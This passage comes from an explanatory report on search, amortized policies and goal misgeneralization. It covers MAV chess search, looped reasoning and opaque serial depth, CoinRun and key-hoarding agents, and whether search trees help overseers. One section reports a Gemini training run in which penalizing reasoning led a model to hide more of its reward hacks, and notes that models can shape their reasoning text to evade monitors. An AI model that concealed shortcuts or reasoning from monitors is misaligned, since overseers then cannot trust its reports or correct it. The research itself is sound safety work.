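The tree has three levels, and the results within a level do not depend on one another, so a network that computes a whole level at once needs only three steps. The training procedure removes written results in groups whose sizes match the levels of the tree. The paper proves that a transformer can learn to solve the task this way without writing the intermediate results.

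This procedure replaces the removed steps with zeros, which keeps the sequence the same length. The zeros carry no information, but the network can still store results at their positions, as it can with the filler numbers in the prompts described earlier. The proof also concerns a task that has a shortcut. If each step needs the result of the one before, and no rearrangement avoids this, a network with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few as the number of steps grows.

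### Search results inside a language model

Board games allow a cleaner test because the same language model can play with or without a search program. Schultz and colleagues trained a transformer called MAV on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position). MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it learned only from game data and cannot hold a conversation.

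MAV reads a position as text, lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and then names its choice. It learned its chess values from searches by Stockfish, the engine also used to train the networks of Ruoss and colleagues, and it can play without searching. MAV still does some written computation before choosing a move, and the user can make the list longer or shorter.

MAV can also simulate the game during a search. Given a position and a move, it writes the next position. An ordinary program runs the Monte Carlo tree search and uses MAV for both the game's rules and the value estimates. Schultz and colleagues call this external search.

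MAV had an estimated chess rating of 2,923 without search and 3,209 with 2,000 simulations per move. The 286-point gap means that the version without search would be expected to score about 16% against the version with search. The researchers calibrated these ratings against Stockfish's published ratings in fast games, and warn that the version with search would be too slow to play at that speed.

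The benefit of search varied by game. In the next table, the ratings come from a separate league for each game.

| Game | Gain from 100 simulations | Gain from 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 118 | 275 |
| Chess960 | 164 | 293 |
| Connect Four | 244 | 347 |
| Hex | 171 | 335 |

These gains somewhat overstate the effect of search. MAV outputs a probability for each of 64 levels of winning chance. The version without search in this table used only the most likely level for each move, while the searching versions used the average over all levels. Using the average without search added 50 points in chess and 65 in Chess960. In Hex, the search also relied on a game engine for the rules, because MAV had not been trained enough in tracking positions.

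In chess, MAV's simulator wrote the correct next position essentially every time on puzzle boards and 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play. At the error rate for random boards, a line of ten moves would contain at least one error about 4% of the time if errors were independent. The search discards output in the wrong format but does not catch a wrong position in the right format.

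The researchers then trained MAV to write out the search. They turned search trees into text and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 40% trees and 60% ordinary data. The fine-tuned model writes out candidate moves, the positions they lead to and their values, carries the values back up the tree, and chooses a move. In one position, MAV initially rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out its three best lines one move further, the fine-tuned model found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

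Playing strength rose with the amount of text. The largest trees tested were four moves wide and two deep, or 21 positions including the starting one. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions.

Schultz and colleagues call this internal search and describe it as distilling the search procedure into the model. The name can mislead, because the model writes the search tree out as text, while the Sokoban agents' search is hidden in their layers. The model has learned how to search and still searches before every move. MAV without search has instead learned the results of Stockfish's searches of training positions.

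This written search has most of what ordinary written reasoning lacks: a simulator that researchers can check against the rules, a value for every leaf, and a known procedure for choosing a move from those values. Anyone with the text can redo the calculation and check whether the chosen move follows from the values, although the values may be wrong.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

When a language model writes a token, it discards most of what it computed in that pass. Its last layer may hold thousands of numbers, but the next pass receives only the chosen token and whatever it can retrieve from earlier activations. A model can avoid this loss by reusing its activations directly. A looped transformer, for example, runs them through the same block of layers several times before it outputs anything. The Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues similarly updated their memory several times before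 each move.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that improved its performance but revealed less of its thinking. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, identifies the technique as looping, also known as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

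Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, pushed back, saying that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). In a statement that Reece reproduces, he also called the monitoring of written reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture.

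Performance scores cannot show how much of the reasoning has moved out of the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but that score measures the whole model's work, whether done in loops or in writing.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the capacity for unwritten reasoning. The idea, which comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is to find the longest path that information can take through a computation without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token.

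The following table applies the definition to a simplified model with 60 layers, counting each layer as one step.

| Design | Steps in sequence before the answer | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 written tokens | About 60,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 written tokens, with all layers looped four times | About 240,000 | 240 |
| 1,000 passes linked by hidden vectors | About 60,000 | About 60,000 |

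Written reasoning greatly increases the total computation without lengthening the unreadable stretches. Looping four times makes those stretches four times as long. Replacing 1,000 written tokens with hidden vectors keeps the total number of steps the same but makes the whole computation one unreadable stretch.

The measure covers what a model could compute without writing it down, which may be more than it actually does. It also counts any text as readable, so a model that wrote irrelevant or incomplete reasoning would get the same result as one that wrote down every important step.

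### A penalty on written reasoning

A training accident at Google shows that a model can continue reward hacking while its written reasoning reveals less of it than before. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

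Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the same run.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end.

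| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. Hacking-related terms fell much more, possibly because the reasoning mentioned a hack once instead of discussing it at length. An overseer who judged the run by those terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen sharply, although the solutions suggested it had increased.

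After the penalty, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often, but the model kept the computation needed to find them. If the penalty had removed that computation, hack-like solutions should have become rarer. The model also continued to write reasoning before its answers, unlike a model with its reasoning switched off. The work of finding shortcuts could have moved from the text into the model's layers, or stayed in the text in less obvious words. The figures do not show which happened.

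Google also did a comparison run in which the thoughts were no longer visible to the training signal. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than longer training alone, caused the decline.

A model can probably leave reasoning out of its written text more easily when that reasoning is short. Returning a memorized test output takes few steps, so a model may be able to do it without writing anything about it. A plan that needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform has to use the text, or hidden vectors if the design provides them. As models become able to do longer tasks without written steps, more shortcuts will fit inside a single pass.

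Models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score is evidence that a model can shape its reasoning text, not that it tends to conceal anything. But it makes a harmless-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of harmless behaviour.

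A monitor can still catch an unmentioned hack if it is visible in the solution, as it would be in a program full of memorized test outputs. The risk of missing the hack is greater when the output looks normal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

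## How a learned value function can carry the wrong goal

A network run without its search usually plays the same game less well. It can also remain skilled but pursue a goal that nobody intended, even if every reward in training was correct. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it is a particular risk for value functions because they assign value to steps toward a reward as well as to the reward itself.

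### Defining goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) says that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a reward $R$ still acts capably in a new environment but earns little of $R$ because it appears to optimize a different reward, $R'$.

To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$. Either the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function, or it came from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. The probabilities of the path under the two explanations are

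$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location were millions of times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route were more than ten times as likely under the device explanation. This calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments, so in their video-game experiments they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

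*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. The paper provisionally takes this to mean that the system could learn to achieve the goal there with little further tuning. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally.

The next table separates goal misgeneralization from two similar failures. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

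| Failure | Example | Score under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The agent gets stuck at an obstacle | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | The developers want the coin but reward reaching the end wall, and the agent runs to the wall | High |
| Goal misgeneralization | The developers reward the coin, and the agent runs past it to the wall | Low |

A system can also have a wrong reward and misgeneralize it, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

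### The coin and the wall

In the CoinRun experiment, the only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Agents missed the coin much less often in the test when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place instead of at the wall. The reduction was about threefold, according to a reader's comment on an earlier account of the work, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*.

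The agents' networks had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic, the learned value function, that estimated the value of the current state. To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, where the coin had been during training, than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

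The actor and the critic had learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor kept running right and passed through it in all 114 cases. jbkjr and Langosco explain that this is possible because the value estimate does not directly choose these agents' actions. If an operator used the same network's values to choose actions, the agent would probably stop at the wall. Which wrong goal the agent pursues can therefore depend on whether the operator uses the actor or the critic.

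### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, the wall and the coin were in the same place throughout training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues studied a goal that was a means to the reward. An agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest took one key to open.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They report a much lower average reward than in training, but give no count of surplus keys.

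Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid where agents earn a point for each apple and lose one when a monster catches them. Shields earn no points but protect against monsters. An agent trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in runs of 200 steps, long after the monsters were gone. It ate fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer runs. Training on runs of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, fixed the problem.

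Language models may bring such habits from their general training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model navigating a grid picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. The paper suggests the model associates keys with progress in games. Some of the pickups may have been accidental if walking onto the key was enough to collect it.

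### Why values credit means

Developers give reward for the outcomes they want, but a value function estimates future reward, so it also assigns high value to the steps that lead to those outcomes. In the experiment with keys and chests, picking up a key earned no reward. But during training, an agent with a key could soon use it to open a chest, which did earn reward. It could therefore expect more future reward than an agent without a key, and an accurate value function had to assign a higher value to having one.

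A network without search needs to assign value to keys as well as to the chests they open. If it valued only chests, nothing would steer it toward a key unless it computed internally that the key leads to a chest. A search can find that connection by simulating the steps.

The training target is a single number that does not record why the state is valuable. The rules "each key is worth a point" and "each key is worth a point if there is a chest left for it" would fit the training mazes equally well, but only the second is still correct when keys outnumber chests.

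Training may pick the wrong rule even when the data contain enough information to identify the right one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light, and training selects agents by their behavior. The shield experiment supports this, since the agent had been rewarded for eating apples and never for a shield.

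### Ten keys and two chests

A small example shows when a search would correct such a value function. The agent starts at S with two keys and has five steps before the run ends. Each k is another key, and each C is a chest.

```
k  k  k  k  k  k  k  k  S  .  .  C  C
```

Opening a chest uses up one key and earns 1 point, with no discounting. Keys were scarce in training and chests were plentiful, so the network learned to estimate future reward as the number of keys in hand. Its input does not include the number of steps remaining. All the searches below simulate the corridor correctly, including when the run ends.

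| Program | Score of going for keys | Score of going for chests | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, comparing the next squares | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Four-step search, true reward | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Five-step search, true reward | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Five-step search, faulty reward model | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The network alone walks left and ends the run with seven keys and no points.

A four-step search can reach both chests, and it correctly predicts 2 points for opening them. But it also adds the network's estimate of what comes afterwards. Going left would leave the agent with six keys, which the network values at 6, while opening the chests would use up both of its keys. So the agent goes left. After that step, only four steps remain, so the search now reaches the end of the run, where unused keys are worth nothing. The agent turns back in time to open one chest.

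A five-step search from the start reaches the end, so the system opens both chests. The search could correct the error only by following the hoarding plan far enough to reach an outcome where the hoard was worthless under the rules.

The last program uses a learned reward model that gives 1 point for each chest and, by mistake, 1 point for each key collected. It searches to the end of the run and still hoards keys, because search can correct a wrong value only if it has a source of correct rewards. In the earlier changed mazes, by contrast, the network's stored values were out of date because someone had moved an opening.

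### When values become rewards

A reward model trained on human choices can learn to reward keys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a little of this reward can ruin an agent's behaviour. The paper's example is a wrongly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization, but it involves the same confusion between means and ends.

An agent moves around a cycle of three states. In the common state it earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then reaches the instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay for any number of steps. From there it can move to the terminal state, where it earns a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state.

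Suppose $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. Under the best possible policy, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. The next table compares each state's reward with its value under that policy, measured relative to the common state.

| State | Reward | Value | 95% reward and 5% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

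The last two states have very different rewards but almost equal values, because the instrumental state leads directly to the terminal one. An agent that used the values properly would still move on to the terminal state.

Suppose developers train an agent on the mixture in the last column. Under this faulty reward, going round the cycle earns about 1.0 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 3.9. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst result possible. Values are harmless when used only as forecasts, but here they are part of the reward, so the agent collects the same forecast again at every step.

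Marklund and colleagues define a faulty reward $\hat r$ as conflating reward and value if, after rescaling,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0, where $c$ is positive and $k$ is any constant. They prove that however small $\beta$ is, the agent gets stuck in this example if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit the states with high rewards but can easily revisit states that have high value and low reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they consider their definition probably too strict for real systems.

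Human feedback can produce this mixture because people judge a short clip partly by where it seems to be heading. A common method of learning rewards assumes they judge only what happens within the clip. If people also count the value of the final state, and each clip is a single step, the method learns the value function instead of the reward, up to a constant.

An experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* seems to show the effect. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stopped at the top and stayed there. A possible remedy, described in *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), is to fit a reward function and a value function to people's choices at the same time, so that credit for future prospects can go to the value function instead of the reward function.

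### Proxies as stored computation

Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might favour a proxy (a stand-in for the intended goal) even when the network could represent the goal itself. An agent that cares only about chests has to work out at every decision how keys, corridors and obstacles affect its ability to open chests. Training can do some of this reasoning in advance by making the agent value keys directly, which leaves the agent more computation for planning how to get them.

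The paper uses evolution as an analogy. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. A proxy like this works as long as it keeps a stable causal connection to the original goal.

This is amortization applied to goals, and it creates a problem for searchless systems. Limits on computation, such as having to answer in a single pass, discourage internal search, but Hubinger and colleagues note that they also favour proxies in networks that search anyway, since working from the real goal takes longer.

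They also see a partial remedy in explicit search with a model trained only to predict reward. Training would correct such a model for any bad prediction, even one that happened to produce good behaviour. This does not guarantee the right goal, though, because many reward models can fit the training data equally well but make different predictions in unfamiliar situations.

It is hard to predict which proxy a network will learn. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both studies used image-processing networks in mazes, so the preference seems to depend on details of the objects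 or the training.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents, some to reach one kind of object and others to reach one kind and then, in a second stage of training, another. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' unintended preferences were therefore mostly consistent. Agents trained in two stages also kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that no longer earned a reward.

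Developers can reduce the problem by choosing training levels differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training to maximize average reward with training to minimize the worst regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist under the first kind of training but not the second. A level where keys are useless may be too rare to affect the average, but an agent that hoards keys has high regret on it. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes the worst regret.

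### Does AlphaZero pursue its reward?

AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, but its search mostly compares learned values. People disagree about whether the system pursues the reward or something its network has learned.

The dispute grew out of *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward if it had to choose between getting reward and completing its task. He argues that training with rewards does not by itself produce such an agent. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that train a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the world. These include the method Langosco and colleagues used, but not AlphaZero's.

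Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, holds that AlphaZero does optimize its reward. With enough simulations, the search would cover the whole game tree and every line would end in a real result, so any mistakes in the learned values would disappear. On this view, the network is a cache that saves search time without changing what the search computes. Gwern also points out that when such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory if that makes the win more certain, which they would not do if their goal were to capture pieces.

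Turner replies that AlphaZero's search improves on the judgments of a learned evaluator, and that most of the system's optimization does not come from searching on the reward itself. The evaluator may track something that correlated with reward in the past. He would agree with Gwern about a system that searched mainly over real rewards. Other critics similarly argue that a planner pursues whatever it uses to score imagined futures, and that AlphaZero usually scores them with its network.

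The sacrifices of territory do not settle the dispute, because the value network also trained on wins and losses, so a program that followed its learned values would give up territory for a safer win too. Gwern's convergence argument is correct in the limit, but that limit is far away, since a chess game of 80 moves, counting both players, with 30 options per move, has about $10^{118}$ possible lines.

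Errors in the learned values do persist at realistic search budgets, as they did when KataGo faced the ring attack. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, by Kong, Ram and Yu, found that AlphaZero played strongly but not perfectly in Connect Four and Chomp, where the right moves could be computed. These results show that search leaves some mistakes uncorrected, but not that it pursues another goal, since KataGo misjudged the ring of stones and was not trying to lose it.

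The two views lead to different expectations about a network without search:

- If the network is a cache, removing the search leaves stored answers that nothing corrects any more. The network should still play to win in familiar positions and go wrong where its answers are out of date. Adding search under the true reward should bring its behaviour back toward winning.
- If the learned values determine what the system seeks, the network alone should seek the same thing as the full system, only less skilfully. Adding search with the same leaf values should make it better at getting that thing, whether or not it is the reward.

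In the corridor, the critics are right about the four-step search, which begins by hoarding keys more efficiently, and Gwern is right about the five-step search, which opens the chests. Which view holds therefore depends largely on how much a decision rests on real results rather than leaf values. In chess, that would favour Gwern's description near the end of a game and the critics' description in the opening. Researchers could test this by adding progressively deeper search to an agent known to hoard keys. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no search program, so their experiments don't settle the question.

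### Better planning toward a wrong goal

If the source of rewards is wrong too, better planning can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with one learned model that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. Improving the next-state model should make the agent less likely to fail through incompetence in a new environment. But if the reward model is systematically biased, it can also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal. For example, an agent with a good map would collect all the useless keys, most of which it might miss with a poor map.

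An experiment described by Shah and colleagues shows that a competent agent can score worse than one that moves at random. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated large negative rewards. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

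*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) develops the argument mathematically for objectives that score only outcomes. It compares an agent that knows nothing about its environment with one that knows the environment and perfectly maximizes a faulty objective. Under the paper's conditions, the ignorant agent is useless but safe, while the capable one tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In the paper's example of a coding agent for an energy grid, random actions would do little damage because getting any change accepted takes considerable skill.

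The same paper proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Dropping an explicit search is one way to limit them, but the theorem does not show whether doing so would limit any real system by the right amount. It also assumes a perfect maximizer, and no system in these experiments is close to one.

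## Whether dropping search hides wrong goals from overseers

An agent that hoards keys instead of opening chests does little harm if somebody notices early. The argument that dropping the search makes a wrong goal harder to notice has five premises:

1. A system with explicit search exposes its objective, the options it considered and the outcomes it predicted.
2. A searchless policy exposes none of these.
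3. The right goal and a wrong one can produce the same behaviour in training.
4. Behavioural tests cannot cover every situation that the system will meet in deployment.
5. Researchers cannot yet reliably recover a network's goal by inspecting its internals.

If all five hold, overseers are less likely to discover a wrong goal when the system runs without its search.

The premises about behaviour apply equally to a system that searches, since its learned values also fit the training data. These premises explain why overseers need evidence beyond behaviour. The argument therefore depends on whether a search record supplies that evidence and whether overseers could get it from the network in some other way.

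### Reading a search tree

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, tested whether people can find an agent's errors by reading its search trees. The agent plays Tug of War, a custom StarCraft II game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march down two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. Before each wave of troops, the agent searches two waves ahead using a learned model of the game and a learned value function. Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours studying the trees, focusing on games the agent had lost.

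They found several impossible predictions. In one, a damaged base regained health, which the rules do not allow. In another, the enemy had troops that none of its buildings could produce. The leaf values also contained errors. One line of play continued after the agent's base had fallen, and the value function still gave the agent a chance of winning. Such errors were not always visible in the agent's choice of action, so someone who only watched the games could have missed them.

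This is good evidence that a search exposes options and predicted outcomes. The system's objective is harder to see in the search, because most lines end at a leaf value from the network. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, showed trees from the same game to people outside the development team, and one participant asked where the percentages came from, which the tree did not show.

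Lam and colleagues made their leaf values more informative by having the network output a separate probability for each way the game could end. In one search tree, two nearly identical leaf states had opposite forecasts about which enemy base would fall, which pointed to a fault in the value function. These separate probabilities help reveal wrong forecasts more than wrong goals. A network that had come to value large armies for their own sake might output a higher chance of winning whenever it had a large army.

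Size is another obstacle to reading a search. The Tug of War search considers 20 of the agent's actions and 10 enemy replies, then 5 actions and 3 replies for the next wave, which gives 3,000 final states for a single decision. At ten seconds each, reading them would take more than eight hours. AlphaZero's one-minute search in chess evaluates about 4.8 million positions, which would take a year and a half to read at the same rate. Lam and colleagues compare unguided reading to searching for a needle in a haystack.

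They looked for mistakes only in decisions made just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. This is a sensible way to find mistakes that lose games, but it would work less well for an agent that successfully pursued a wrong goal, because its estimates might never drop.

A program can also do some of the reading. After noticing a base regaining health, the team wrote a script to look for the same error in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, it found the error at the decision just before the agent lost. The script could check thousands of states because the team already knew what to look for.

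*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) showed that seeing an agent's search tree is not enough for people to find its bugs reliably. Everyone in the experiment could see the Tug of War game and a full explanation of the agent's search. One group also followed a review procedure adapted from military debriefings, in which they considered what should happen at each decision, described what did happen and explained why. On average, participants in this group were almost six times as likely as the others to find any particular bug.

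Language models might help people read search trees, but early results are weak. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, had Llama 3.3 answer 21 questions about recorded searches in a small grid world with slippery ice. Fifteen answers mentioned all the key evidence the researchers checked for, but an answer can mention evidence and still get it wrong. The example explanation printed in the paper gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The agent's chosen move had a risk of 58.4%, so the lower figure would have made moving down the safer option.

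All these trees consist of states that people can understand, such as troop counts or squares on a grid. MuZero instead searches over lists of numbers that its network has learned to compute, and nobody designed those numbers to have a meaning. Lam and colleagues expect such trees to be harder to interpret. Dropping the search from such a system removes a record that overseers could hardly read anyway.

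### What remains without the tree

Overseers of a searchless policy can still see its move probabilities or action values, so they know which options scored well. They lose the predicted states and replies that led to each score. With a language model, written reasoning may supply some of this missing information, although the penalty in Google's Gemini 4 Argon run made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its shortcuts.

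If the operator keeps the value network, overseers can also test it directly by giving it two versions of a state that differ in one feature and comparing the values. A test like this, which needed no search, showed that the CoinRun critic's values did not depend on the coin. That result reveals more about what the critic valued than thousands of unexplained leaf values would have.

The method depends on someone suspecting that the network might ignore the coin. It also shows only what the critic has learned, which can be misleading when the actor has learned something else, as in CoinRun.

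### Explicit search as a safeguard

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building a search program into a system may reduce the benefit of the network learning its own internal search, because the network then has less optimization left to do. If they are right, developers who remove the program lose a search they can inspect and also strengthen the pressure toward an internal search that they can't inspect.

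The paper's toy model does not produce this effect by itself, because a search program would add a fixed number of bits to each situation's total without changing how much internal search is best. The effect appears only if more optimization eventually stops helping. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of situation, training alone supplied 10 bits per situation, and internal search raised this to 28. If 28 bits are enough for perfect performance, a search program that supplies the other 18 makes internal search unnecessary.

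Switching off the search after training leaves the weights unchanged, so the network cannot develop a search of its own as a result. The pressure to develop one increases only if developers train the network further without the search program, as Miłosz and colleagues did with their chess network.

AlphaZero's training method weakens the safeguard in a different way, because it rewards the network for predicting what the search will choose, and looking ahead internally is one way to predict better. Leela's T82 network learned from the results of a search program and still developed look-ahead. The safeguard is more plausible in the design Hubinger and colleagues describe, where the network supplies only the objective and the program does all the optimizing. Researchers could test the safeguard by training matched networks with and without a search program and comparing how well probes decode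 future moves, but no such comparison seems to exist.

### Behaviour as evidence of a goal

Hubinger and colleagues express the problem with behavioural evidence in two equations. Suppose a network chooses its behaviour by optimizing an internal objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, while the developers train it on another, $O_{\text{base}}$. Then

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

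The first equation selects the weights $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the developers' objective. The internal objective affects that score only through the policy, so two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor as long as that is the easiest source of dust, but in a new house it might vacuum the soil out of a plant pot. Another imaginary robot has the goal of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It behaves well only because of this mistake, so giving it a better model of the world could make it behave worse.

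The second robot shows that adding search can create risks as well as improve safety. More accurate planning can expose a wrong goal, but it also lets the robot act on that goal if the planner controls the robot.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that earlier theoretical work shows an observer can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour under strong assumptions. These are that the observer can see the whole environment and design new environments, and that the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a misaligned goal may behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

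Testing every case is impractical even in modest environments. If a level has 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are about a million combinations, and testing one per second would take 12 days. With 40 features, it would take about 35,000 years. But overseers do not need to test everything if they can guess the likely mistakes. Once someone suspects that an agent is running to the wall rather than to the coin, a few levels with the coin elsewhere can show whether they are right.

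Overseers may also be able to measure the reward in deployment. Anyone who counted coins would notice that the CoinRun agent was missing them. This doesn't help when nobody measures the intended outcome after deployment, and it comes too late when a single failure does serious harm. Tests cannot cover everything that happens in deployment, but this matters most in those two cases.

### Millidge's case for systems without search

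Beren Millidge considers direct optimizers less predictable than amortized ones. With enough computing time, a tree search can reach behaviour arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. An amortized system is limited by how far its network generalizes, and he expects it to stay close to the behaviour in its training data. If those data make unsafe outcomes unlikely, more computation should make the system safer, because the network will fit the data more accurately.

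He also thinks developers may be able to predict how amortized systems behave on unfamiliar inputs by extrapolating from networks' regular improvement with size and data. He considers these systems less likely than direct optimizers to gain abilities suddenly from little data. He expects advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization and rely mostly on amortization, but says he is highly uncertain about this.

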